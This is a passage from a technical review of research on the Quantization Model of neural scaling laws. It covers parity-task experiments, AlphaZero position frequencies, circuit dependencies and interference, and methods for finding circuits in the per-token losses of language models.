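Michaud and colleagues used a much shorter list of 500 subtasks. With that list and $a = 0.4$, the loss falls with an average slope of 0.61 on logarithmic axes between the 10th and the 100th subtask learned, compared with 0.39 for an endless list. The list's finite length may therefore explain some of the steepness they measured. It cannot explain all their measurements, because it steepens the curve most when $a$ is small, where the measured parameter exponents were too low.

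### Calibrating on one skill and predicting five

A real network has no ready-made skill functions and must discover which bits matter. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by adding one constant for each limited resource. They fitted these constants to two-layer networks trained on a single skill:

- The network learned at 1/22 of the speed of the model with built-in skills.
- It needed about 800 examples of a skill.
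- It needed about four hidden neurons per skill.

They then trained networks on five skills with $a = 0.6$, each depending on 3 of 32 bits, and compared the results with the model without fitting the constants again. The calibrated model implies the following requirements:

| Skill | Share of examples | Learning time, relative to skill 1 | Training examples needed | Hidden neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
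| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,100 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,800 | 12 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 5% | 13.1 | 17,700 | 20 |

In averages over at least ten runs, the networks learned the skills at about the predicted times, dataset sizes and widths. This is a more demanding test than fitting a power law to the total loss, because it involved predicting five separate transitions using constants from a different experiment.

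The shapes of the transitions matched less well. Networks took longer than predicted to reach full strength, because several neurons jointly compute one parity and some of them develop slowly. With limited data, the transitions were more abrupt than predicted. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the more common skills.

Results also varied considerably between runs when the number of neurons was the limit. Some networks learned a rarer skill and missed a more common one, so the learning probability $q_k$ did not drop cleanly from 1 to 0 at a particular rank. Michaud and colleagues' assumption that networks learn circuits strictly in order of usefulness is therefore only approximately true, even in these experiments.

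Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer, with $a = 0.9$, and recorded when each skill reached 5% of full strength. The time taken was proportional to $1/p_k$, as their model predicts, whereas Michaud and colleagues had found $p_k^{-0.81}$. Michaud and colleagues measured later, near the end of the transition, when the loss on a subtask fell below 0.1 bits. Their networks also had to learn a hundred times as many subtasks as the ones in Nam and colleagues' main experiments. Either difference might explain the discrepancy.

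The success with five skills depended on knowing what the skills were and how often each occurred. Someone forecasting a language model's abilities knows neither. The five frequencies also differed by a factor of only 13, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the calibration would work for hundreds of skills.

### Board games with countable positions

Board games fall between parity and text. Their rules, not the experimenter, determine how often each position occurs, and researchers can count the positions. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted them for AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position, and a search through possible continuations uses these estimates to choose a move.

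In Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers, the frequency of a position fell roughly as a power of its rank, with exponents between 0.75 and 1.05. Random moves also produced a power law in Connect Four and Pentago, so skilled play isn't needed to produce it. A game starts from one position and branches with every move, so a few early positions occur very often and an enormous number of later ones occur rarely.

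In Connect Four, the networks' estimates were generally best for the most frequent positions and worse for rarer ones, even though the most frequent positions are harder to evaluate. These positions are openings, and a conventional solver takes far longer to evaluate them because so much of the game lies ahead. The networks' greater accuracy on them supports the assumption that frequency largely determines the order of learning, in a setting where nobody imposed the frequencies.

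The Quantization Model fits less well in other ways. It predicts low loss up to some rank and high loss beyond it, but Neumann and Gros found that loss rose gradually with rank. They attribute this to positions not being independent units, since knowledge about one position also helps with similar ones. The exponents also correspond to $1+a$, which makes $a$ close to zero or negative, but the power law for the loss requires a positive $a$. These results suggest that positions can't be counted as if each were a separate circuit.

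Neumann and Gros also changed the frequencies directly. After training, they varied how randomly the Connect Four networks chose their moves. Less randomness made the same games recur and steepened the power law among the rarer positions. The exponent relating playing strength to network size changed with it, although the networks were equally likely to choose the best move throughout the range they compared.

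They conclude that the distribution of positions has a causal effect on the scaling law. But the relationship was curved, while the Quantization Model predicts a straight line. At the lowest settings, a small set of repeated positions made up 75% to 90% of everything the networks encountered, so the influence of the rest is hard to judge. The experiment took place after training, so it changed which positions mattered for the result but not which ones the networks had learned.

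### Larger networks that play worse

In Oware and Checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with different settings became even stronger, so the decline in Oware was not caused by reaching perfect play.

Checkers and Oware both remove pieces from the board, so many different games lead to the same small set of nearly empty boards. For example, two kings can be arranged on a Checkers board in only 992 ways. Some late positions are therefore as frequent as openings, although they are easy to play and matter little to the result. When Oware positions are ranked by frequency, late positions make up more than 80% of those beyond a rank somewhat above 100.

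The larger Oware networks evaluated late positions more accurately than the smaller ones did, but they were worse on early positions, which were both frequent and important. During training, the largest network at first improved on early positions, then stopped improving and eventually got worse, while its estimates for late positions kept getting better. The Quantization Model does not account for this trade-off, because it assumes that extra capacity lets a network learn rarer circuits in addition to the common ones.

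Neumann and Gros suggest that the cause is how AlphaZero generates its own training targets. As the players improve, the likely winner from an opening position changes, so the network must revise what it has learned, whereas the likely winner from a nearly empty board late in the game hardly changes. Earlier research on reinforcement learning found that shifting targets can leave some neurons permanently inactive, which would make such revision harder. The targets don't shift in this way when a language model trains on a fixed body of text. The explanation is also untested for Oware, where removing all late positions from the training data did not eliminate the decline.

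## Circuits that depend on one another

In multitask sparse parity, knowing the answer to one subtask does not help with any other. Circuits for ordinary text are unlikely to be so separate. A network may have to learn one circuit before it can learn another, two circuits may compete for the same parameters or training signal, and learning one circuit may damage another already learned. All of these violate independence, but only some make the total loss of a single run hard to predict.

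### A prerequisite that half the runs learn

Suppose $m$ circuits of equal weight share a prerequisite, which a run learns with probability 0.5. The prerequisite does not lower the loss by itself. Runs that have it learn each of the $m$ circuits independently with probability 0.9, and runs that lack it learn none of them. The fraction of the circuits that a run learns has a mean of 0.45 and a variance of

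$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{m} + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9^2 = \frac{0.045}{m} + 0.2025$$

The first term comes from chance among runs that have the prerequisite, and it shrinks as $m$ grows. The second comes from the prerequisite itself and does not contain $m$.

| Number of circuits | Standard deviation with the shared prerequisite | Standard deviation if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
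| 10 | 0.455 | 0.157 |
| 100 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.005 |

If the circuits together can lower the loss by 0.1 nats and there are many of them, a run ends with either all 0.1 nats of that loss remaining or about 0.01, never near the mean of 0.055.

Adding prerequisites would reduce the standard deviation, although adding circuits does not. If 10,000 circuits are divided equally among 10 independent prerequisites, the standard deviation falls to 0.14. It is 0.045 with 100 prerequisites and 0.014 with 1,000. Even if 99% of runs learn a single shared prerequisite, the standard deviation is still about 0.09, because one run in a hundred misses every circuit that depends on it.

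### Subtasks that become learnable after others

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) changed the parity tasks so that some build on others. In compositional multitask sparse parity, no two subtasks share any positions, and more than one control bit can be 1. The correct answer is the parity of the bits at all the selected subtasks' positions. An example is atomic if it selects one subtask and composite if it selects several.

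The main experiment had four subtasks, each depending on 4 of 64 task bits, and a composite task that combined all four and so depended on 16 bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions from 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. The researchers trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on equal numbers of examples from the five tasks. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, while none of the 40 networks trained only on composite examples did.

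How often a circuit is used cannot explain this on its own. Removing the atomic examples raised the composite task's share of the data from 20% to 100%, yet the fraction of runs that learned the task fell from 68% to zero.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four atomic parities and the second combines them by computing the parity of only those four values. Networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task in 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly. These networks still did better with atomic examples than without, so combining results in a later layer cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also stress that the task is contrived. In many real domains, training on narrow data works well. A self-driving car, for example, does not need to learn from a library of text.

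In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network learns a composite task last simply because longer parities are harder. They trained a network on two 2-bit parities and on the parity of all four of those bits, and it began to learn the third task just after mastering the first two. When they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later. The two versions are equally hard on their own, so the network must have reused something from the first two tasks when it learned the composite one.

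### Demand and conditional complexity

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat combine frequency and dependence in a single rule. They call the use frequency $p_k$ the demand for a circuit. In one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the parameters move towards circuit $k$ by about $\eta p_k s_k$, where $s_k$ is the average pull of an example that requires it. If the parameters have to travel a distance $d_k$, the time needed is

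$$T_k \approx \frac{d_k}{\eta\,p_k\,s_k} = \frac{\kappa_k}{\eta\,p_k}, \qquad \kappa_k = \frac{d_k}{s_k}$$

Here $\kappa_k$ is the circuit's conditional complexity, which depends on what the network can already do. For example, computing $x^8$ is hard from scratch but much easier for a network that can square a number and apply the operation three times. The network next learns the circuit with the highest priority, $p_k/\kappa_k$, among those whose prerequisites are in place.

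Without an independent measure of $\kappa_k$, this rule could fit almost any learning order after the fact. Parity tasks allow a fairer test because an experimenter can make them equally complex. With 64 such tasks, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80. In four repeats it ranged from −0.63 to −0.77, so frequency strongly affected the order but did not fully determine it.

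The researchers then arranged the tasks in trees, a design they call hierarchical sparse parity. The answer at the root of each tree is the parity of two bits. Every other node combines its own two-bit parity with its parent's answer using NAND, an operation that gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. The network receives the bits and a label for the node, but no information about the tree. In a hierarchy of 60 nodes, learning time scaled as $p_k^{-0.98}$, and each extra level of depth increased it by about 14%. This delay is much smaller than it would be if the network could learn a node only after learning its parent.

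Whether a network used the parents at all depended on the data. The table shows results from two-level trees in three runs.

| How much more frequent the children were than their parents | Children learned before their parents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

When children were common enough, networks mostly learned them directly. Changing the mixture of training data can therefore remove a dependency between two circuits, even when the task stays the same.

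### Gains that depend on order

Composition can also break additivity. Suppose a task is the NAND of two independent parities, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A network that knows neither can only predict the overall frequency of the answers, which gives a loss of 0.811 bits. A network that knows one of them has a loss of 0.5 bits, since half the time that parity is 0 and settles the answer, and otherwise the answer is a coin toss. With indicators $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the two parities, the loss in bits is

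$$0.811 - 0.311X_1 - 0.311X_2 - 0.189X_1X_2$$

Whichever parity comes first lowers the loss by 0.311 bits, and the other lowers it by 0.5. Neither has a fixed weight $w_k$.

Minniti and colleagues observed such a staircase in a network trained on 32 tasks, each of which combined a private bit with a parity shared by eight tasks. On the task they examined, the network learned the private part by step 750. The loss then stayed near half a bit for more than 10,000 steps before dropping to almost zero as the network learned the shared part. This was a single run, and the match in loss levels does not prove that the network computes the two parts separately.

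### A hierarchy that still gives a power law

Suppose circuits form levels, with deeper ones building on shallower ones. Let $W(d)$ be the number of circuits down to depth $d$, and let $p(d)$ be the typical demand for a circuit at that depth. Minniti and colleagues assume that the two change at balanced rates:

$$\log p(d) = -(1+a)\log W(d) + \text{constant}$$

A circuit at depth $d$ has a rank of about $W(d)$, so demand falls with rank as $k^{-(1+a)}$. The Quantization Model assumes this distribution, and the same scaling laws follow. If each level has twice as many circuits as the one above and each is needed 2.53 times less often, then $1+a = \log 2.53/\log 2$ and $a = 0.34$.

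Many hierarchies would not satisfy this condition. If the number of circuits grew only as a power of depth while demand halved at every level, the loss would fall faster than any power law. The derivation also requires circuits at the same depth to have similar demand, missing circuits to have similar effects wherever they are needed, and the network to learn circuits roughly in order of demand. It therefore replaces an assumption about frequencies with one about the shape of a hierarchy. The new assumption is easier to justify, since predicting text requires a few general routines often and many specialised ones rarely, but nobody has measured how quickly the number of circuits grows or demand falls with depth in a language model.

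The researchers built parity trees with three values of $a$ and compared the exponents with the predictions. For data, they also fitted the earlier and later halves of each learning curve separately.

| $a$ | Fitted parameter exponent (prediction: $a$) | Predicted data exponent | Fitted data exponent | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
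| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.34 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The parameter exponents match far better than those from the 2023 parity experiments. However, each comes from ten network sizes with one seed. For the largest $a$, the researchers also used earlier checkpoints of three networks that became unstable late in training. The data exponents confirm little because they change so much within a single curve.

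### Candidate circuits in a small transformer

Minniti and colleagues also looked for circuits in a network whose parts nobody had labelled. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 examples to write numbers as English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". At successive points in training, they estimated how much the current update to each layer would improve each prediction. They then searched for groups of predictions that improved together, which gave 13 candidate circuits.

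A simplified model built from these candidates had 36% as many parameters as the transformer and chose the same next word as the transformer 85% of the time. It wrote only 46% of held-out numbers entirely correctly, compared with 70% for the transformer. In a finer decomposition of the same run, candidates with a higher ratio of demand to complexity tended to form earlier, as the priority rule predicts. The rank correlation between this ratio and learning time ranged from −0.74 to −0.78, depending on a threshold in the method. The measure of complexity was rough, based on how much of the network each update involved.

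Other results fit the all-or-nothing picture less well. The candidate circuits, which are either on or off for each prediction, accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation in the estimated improvements, depending on the layer. The same number of unrestricted components accounted for 75% to 79%. About a fifth of the estimated effect was negative, which means some predictions got worse under updates that helped overall.

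### Competition for the training signal

Circuits that have no computation in common can still delay one another. Liu and colleagues used Adam to train a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If learning time were proportional to $1/p_k$, the rarer task would take ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, and rapid progress on it began just after the network finished learning the more frequent one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect and explain it with three models of decreasing detail.

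In the Geometry model, each skill corresponds to a direction in parameter space. The skill level $s_i$ is how far the parameters have moved in that direction, and the loss is $\sum_i p_i(1-s_i)^2$. If the directions are perpendicular, ordinary gradient descent develops each skill independently. SignGD, a simple relative of Adam, moves every parameter by a fixed amount, and the gradient determines only whether the move is up or down. Suppose a common skill pushes one parameter up with strength 0.9 and a rare skill pushes it down with strength 0.1. The parameter takes a full step up, as if the rare skill did not exist. Once the common skill is complete, its push disappears and the parameter takes full steps down for the rare skill. Adam's behavior falls between that of gradient descent and that of SignGD.

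The Resource model leaves out the individual parameters and treats training as a limited resource that the skills share in proportion to their current gradients:

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{p_i(1-s_i)}{\sum_j p_j(1-s_j) + N_0}$$

The constant $N_0$ represents updates lost to noise, and $\eta$ is an effective learning rate. If $N_0 = 0$, summing this equation over all skills makes the numerator equal to the denominator. The total $\sum_i s_i$ then rises at the constant rate $\eta$, whatever the frequencies, so the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of steps. The Domino model is the extreme case, in which frequencies are so unequal that the network learns one skill at a time and takes the same number of steps for each.

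This changes the scaling exponent for training steps. If $n$ grows as $t$ instead of $t^{1/(1+a)}$, the reducible loss falls as $t^{-a}$ instead of $t^{-a/(1+a)}$. For $a = 0.34$, training for ten times as many steps removes 54% of the reducible loss, compared with 44% under the original assumption.

The parameter exponent is also $a$, so the Domino model implies that the two exponents are equal. The refitted Chinchilla exponents are nearly equal, at 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. Liu and colleagues point out the agreement but do not claim that the model fully describes scaling. When they repeated the multitask parity experiment with different Adam settings, the exponents changed. The best-performing settings tended to give exponents between $a/(1+a)$ and $a$.

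Wasted updates are one way to get an intermediate exponent. As training continues, the sum in the denominator shrinks until $N_0$ dominates it. Each skill then develops at a rate proportional to its frequency, and the exponent returns to $a/(1+a)$. A curve that spans both regimes would have an average slope between their two slopes.

The competition depends on shared parameters. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained networks to square two numbers, one of which was rarely present. Across 100 seeds, standard networks learned the common task before the rare one. Networks with separate parts for the two tasks did not learn them in sequence.

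### Interference and the retention of rare skills

A network with more skills than parameters cannot give every skill a direction perpendicular to all the others. In the Geometry model, progress on one skill then improves or worsens others. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, some skills never developed, and some ended up worse than random guessing.

The total loss could still follow a power law. With frequencies proportional to $1/k$ ($a = 0$), counting missing circuits gives a parameter exponent of zero, but the simulated exponent was about 0.34, so interference can change the exponent greatly. The simulated value is close to Chinchilla's, though this may be a coincidence.

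Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, examined how interference affects rare tasks. In their artificial setup, a network of width $N$ summarises each input in $N$ numbers and uses them for up to 32 regression tasks of different frequencies. Each task has its own features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by its importance within that task, much like the weight $w_k$. They proved that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. A wider network therefore keeps every feature that a narrower one does and adds less useful ones. This order, which the Quantization Model assumes, follows here from minimising the loss.

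Width also determines whether progress on a rare task lasts until its next example. Training on common tasks changes the network only to the extent that it has not yet solved them. A narrow network never fully solves the common tasks, so their updates keep overwriting what it learned from rare examples. Once a wide network has solved them almost completely, their updates become weak and progress on the rare task can accumulate.

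To test this, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied the missed examples in one batch, keeping the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks improved after each batch but lost the gain before the next one, while wide networks kept much of it. The Quantization Model considers only how many examples use a circuit, so it predicts no effect from their spacing.

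Huang and colleagues then trained language models of the OLMo design, with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text, using 100 arbitrary tokens for the numbers 0 to 99. One task was to decide which of two numbers was larger, and the other was to add them and keep the last two digits. Larger models learned the tasks when examples were much rarer than smaller models needed, including for pairs of numbers they had not seen. For the same total number of examples, the loss on the comparison task was higher when the examples arrived in bursts every 100 batches than when they were spread evenly.

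Gradient measurements support the same explanation. In the 20-million-parameter model, the updates from ordinary text often pointed partly along the direction that mattered for the comparison task. Their cosine similarity with that direction averaged 0.10 but varied widely between batches. In the billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero. But the researchers measured only the neurons most involved in the task, so the rest of the network might behave differently.

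These results suggest that larger models learn more partly because their circuits interfere with one another less. The small artificial networks had enough capacity for each task by itself and failed only when they had to learn it alongside the others. In such cases $q_k$ depends on the whole data mixture, and making a task more frequent may require fewer resources than training a larger model. Huang and colleagues consider interference only part of the explanation, since larger networks can also represent more and make better use of their data. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long.

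### Which dependence averages out

Competition for space can make the total loss more predictable. Suppose 100 equally useful circuits compete for exactly 50 places, and each run fills the places at random. Every circuit has $q_k = 0.5$, but all runs have the same loss. The correlation between any two circuits is −1/99, which is just enough to reduce the variance of the total to zero. A forecaster could predict the total exactly but could do no better than chance at predicting whether a run would learn a given circuit.

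The total number of circuits learned is also predictable when a network learns them one after another, if the time each takes is independent of the others. Suppose these times have a standard deviation equal to half their mean. By the time a typical run has learned 10,000 circuits, the number learned has a standard deviation between runs of about 50, or 0.5%. One slow circuit delays all the later ones, but slow and fast circuits largely offset each other. The relative spread falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of circuits learned, as it does for independent circuits.

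A circuit that never forms is a much more serious problem than one that forms late. If each circuit in this sequence had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of never forming and blocking every circuit after it, only 37% of runs would get through the first 10,000 circuits. Runs would differ widely even though each circuit was almost certain to form once the network reached it.

How much prerequisites matter for a language model therefore depends on whether the widely needed ones form reliably. Under the priority rule, the network tends to learn a prerequisite early if many circuits need it, because demand for it is high. Nearly every run should have it by the time most of the dependent circuits are on the frontier, so it then adds little to the spread. The exceptions would be widely needed prerequisites that are very hard to learn, because some runs could still lack them when a large part of the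 loss depends on them.

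## Looking beneath the mean loss of language models

Researchers plotted the loss on each part separately for parity tasks, but they cannot do this for a language model because they have no list of the circuits that ordinary text requires. The closest substitute is the loss on each token, which presumably depends on far fewer circuits than the mean loss does.

### The loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens held out from training. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The measurements gave a curve of loss against model size for every token.

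Some of these curves stay level and then drop between two neighbouring sizes, as the loss on a parity subtask does. On most tokens, the loss improves at several sizes, and on some it gets worse. This is consistent with the sum over circuits, because the weight $w_k$ is an average over all the data, so a circuit that lowers the mean loss can still raise the loss on some tokens. For example, the formation of induction heads made models worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

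The pooled Pythia losses also lack the two peaks, one near 1 bit and one near zero, seen in the multitask sparse parity experiments. Pythia losses near zero are by far the most common, and become more so in larger models, but they add little to the mean. Most of the mean comes from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between about 3% and 0.1%.

The missing second peak is only weak evidence against all-or-nothing circuits. Tokens differ in how predictable they are before and after the model learns a given circuit. A mixture of many different losses would have no clear second peak even if every token depended on exactly one circuit.

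### Tokens that depend on several circuits

The gradual curves are harder to explain. Michaud and colleagues interpret them as coming from polygenic examples, whose prediction depends on several circuits, in contrast to the monogenic examples that depend on one. In the notation used so far, the loss on token $x$ is

$$\ell_x = c_x - \sum_k g_{xk}X_k$$

where $c_x$ is the loss without any circuits and $g_{xk}$ is the gain from circuit $k$ on that token. The weight $w_k$ is the mean of $g_{xk}$ over the data. If only one gain differs from zero, the curve has a single step. If ten do, and the network learns those ten circuits at different sizes, the curve may look smooth. Michaud and colleagues describe a spectrum between these extremes and say that most tokens appear to be polygenic.

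This reply makes the theory difficult to refute, because no single curve could count against it. A curve measured at seven model sizes can change in only six places, so six circuits with freely chosen gains can reproduce any falling curve exactly, or any curve if gains can also be negative. A sharp drop then counts as a monogenic token and a gradual decline as a polygenic one.

Michaud shares this worry. The 2023 paper calls the idea that everything a model learns is discrete underneath "probably our riskiest assumption", and adds that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than a great many hidden steps.

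The theory predicts more about many tokens together, because tokens share circuits. A circuit that helps with one token in a thousand should produce a step at the same place in the curves of about 10,000 of the 10 million tokens. Seven model sizes are too few to test this, since every step must fall in one of the six gaps between them. Snapshots from a training run offer many more places where steps could coincide, and the newer methods described below use them.

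### Sharp drops that could be chance

Even the sharp curves may be due to chance, because each point comes from a single training run and a token's loss can vary randomly between runs. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that this noise could produce apparent jumps, and Naomi Saphra has raised the same objection. Picking out sharp curves from many tokens makes the problem worse. If random variation gave only one token in 10,000 a clean step, a search through 10 million tokens would still find about a thousand.

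Comparing models of one size trained with different random seeds, as Michaud has done with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, can show how much a token's loss varies by chance. If models of the same size differ by 2 nats on a token, a drop of 2 nats between two sizes is weak evidence that size affects the loss on that token. Measuring how the loss changes between sizes requires several runs at each size.

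The 2023 paper suggests averaging each token's loss over seeds and checking whether the average still falls abruptly. But the average can fall smoothly even if learning is all-or-nothing in every run, because the probability of learning may rise gradually with model size. The spread of losses across individual runs is more informative. Around the size where the average is falling, a monogenic token should have a low loss in some runs and a high loss in others, like the two groups of runs that Zhao and colleagues found on whole tasks.

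### Grouping tokens by their gradients

To find circuits that help predict several tokens, Michaud and colleagues compared the gradients of the model's loss on different tokens, a method they call Quanta Discovery from Gradients. Each gradient shows how the loss on one token would change if each parameter changed slightly. If two predictions use the same mechanism, their gradients should be large for the same parameters and point in similar directions.

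They applied it to the smallest of the seven models, which has 70 million parameters, or 19 million without the conversion tables. The procedure was as follows:

1. Select 10,000 tokens on which the model's loss is below 0.1 nats, meaning that it gives the correct token a probability above 90%. Leave out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because these are very common and cluster badly.
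2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token, using only the parameters in the attention layers and the feed-forward layers between them.
3. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
4. Measure the angle between the gradients of every pair of tokens, about 50 million pairs in all, and convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the tokens into a chosen number of groups, such as 400, so that similarities are high within groups and low between them. The algorithm for this step is called spectral clustering.

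One of the best clusters contains tokens that continue a numerical sequence. The correct tokens are different numbers, so the gradients must have captured something more general than the answer. Most clusters consist of a single repeated token, but Michaud and colleagues read them and found that the token usually appeared for a shared reason. Other clusters had no recognisable theme.

They also tried the method on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. One trivial cluster contained the word "time" after "Once upon a". Another contained commas after phrases such as "A few moments later", and a third contained tokens from nouns the story had already mentioned, such as the second half of "sunflower".

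These examples suggest that gradients carry information about which mechanism a model uses, but they provide little evidence that the clusters are circuits. Michaud and colleagues judged coherence by reading the clusters, and a group of similar predictions does not reveal the computation behind them. Spectral clustering also puts each token in exactly one group, which assumes that every token is monogenic, an assumption they call probably unrealistic. They chose well-predicted tokens partly because they expected more of these to be monogenic, so the sample leaves out the poorly predicted tokens that make up most of the remaining loss.

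### Cluster sizes and the power law

If clusters correspond to circuits, their sizes should reflect how often the model uses each circuit to predict text. The Pythia models' loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so under the Quantization Model, cluster size should be proportional to rank raised to the power $-1.083$. The measured exponent was about $-1.24$.

Michaud and colleagues considered this encouraging but put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The slope depends on the number of clusters, which the researchers have to choose, so they drew curves for many cluster counts and measured the slope of the curves' outer edge between ranks 100 and 1,000. Some individual curves did not look like power laws.

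The sample is also small for this purpose. If 10,000 tokens fell into 1,000 groups whose sizes followed the expected power law, the group of rank 100 would contain about 12 tokens and the group of rank 1,000 would contain one. Moving a few tokens between clusters can noticeably change the sizes in this range.

A slope of $-1.24 \pm 0.2$ puts the constant $a$ between 0.04 and 0.44. A hundred times as many parameters would remove 17% of the reducible loss if $a$ were 0.04, and 87% if it were 0.44. The range includes both the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured in the total loss and the 0.34 in the original Chinchilla fit for reducible loss, so we can't use cluster sizes to determine which of the two reflects the frequencies of circuits.

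Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the subtask frequencies were proportional to $k^{-1.4}$. Tokens from the same subtask did have more similar gradients, but the clusters gave a slope of about $-1.1$, which was too shallow by 0.3 even though the data really did consist of separate parts. If the method also underestimated the steepness for text, the true slope there would be even further from the expected one.

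In a simulation that replaced gradients with random vectors scattered around a centre for each subtask, the method again had errors of about 0.2. With many dimensions and a lot of noise, the simulated curves had the same bends as the language model's curves. The irregular curves are therefore compatible with an underlying power law, but for the same reason they are poor evidence for one.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the mean

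The weakest assumption of gradient clustering is that each token depends on only one circuit. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents a method that avoids this assumption and follows a model through training. It starts from a simpler approach, which replaces the mean with a separate loss curve for each token and groups tokens whose losses change at the same time. That approach fails if the model learns two unrelated circuits at once, or if a token depends on two circuits, because its curve then matches neither group.

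They therefore also divide the change in each token's loss among directions in parameter space. Between two snapshots, the parameters move from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. The part of the change in token $x$'s loss that belongs to a direction $b$ is approximately

$$(b \cdot \nabla \ell_x)\,\bigl(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\bigr)$$

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss in that direction, and the second is how far the parameters moved in it. Suppose the parameters move 0.02 along one direction, where the slope is −5 nats per unit, and 0.01 along another, where the slope is +3. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.10 nats and the second raises it by 0.03. The token's ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.07. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature and call the method Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation, or POLCA.

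At each snapshot, they choose the directions in which the mean loss curves most sharply, leaving out any they have already covered. They then discard directions along which the mean loss does not fall overall, because some directions reflect only back-and-forth movement during training. For each remaining direction, they add up each token's changes in loss over time and cluster the resulting curves, so the same token can belong to different groups for different directions.

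Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested a model trained to add two three-digit numbers. When they clustered the ordinary loss curves, the groups corresponded to the position of the digit in the answer. The decomposed curves also revealed a group for carrying. A digit that needs a carry depends on both its position and the carry, so it is polygenic in the sense Michaud and colleagues proposed. Kangaslahti and colleagues also found groups that correspond to interpretable skills in a model trained on English text.

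These results are better evidence for shared components than for all-or-nothing learning. The researchers date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and they call the breakthrough hidden if this moment falls, on average, after the ordinary loss has levelled off. Even a very gradual curve has such a moment, so the date alone does not show how abrupt the change was.

The choice of directions may also affect the results. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that a skill need not correspond to one fixed direction throughout training. If the direction changes, a single gradual improvement could appear as several shorter ones. Because the method divides up changes in the loss, it cannot detect the early stages that Naidu and colleagues found with probes, during which the loss does not change.

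### A similar order in different models

The Quantization Model also assumes a fixed learning order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim, the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. It predicts that different models acquire skills in a similar order, with simple skills coming before the tasks that combine them.

They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite ones. One composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires the grammatical change and capital letters. They tested about 20 snapshots of each of ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models came from four families and had trained on different data. They counted a task as learned at the first snapshot where the model answered more than 80% of the task's questions correctly.

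The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and later the harder composite and reasoning tasks. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 over all 45 pairs of models, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. If learning times were normally distributed without ties, this would mean that two models agree about four times in five on which of two tasks comes first.

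This consistency depends on what counts as learning a task. Liu and colleagues also tried thresholds relative to the best score that each model ever reached on the task:

| A task counts as learned when accuracy first reaches | Pairs of models | Mean rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| 80%, and stays there for three snapshots | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
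| 50% | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds are misleading for weak models. If a model's best score on a task is 10%, it passes a threshold of half its best score at 5%, when it still can't do the task. This is plausible, but fixed thresholds are also biased. Tasks that a model never learns tie for last in the order in which it learns tasks, so tasks that are too hard for every model raise the correlation without adding information about when models learn.

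The results for composite tasks were less uniform. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the composite task no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it learned the composite before one of the components, and in 3 cases before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter, which suggests that the separate test of that skill was unexpectedly hard for some models.

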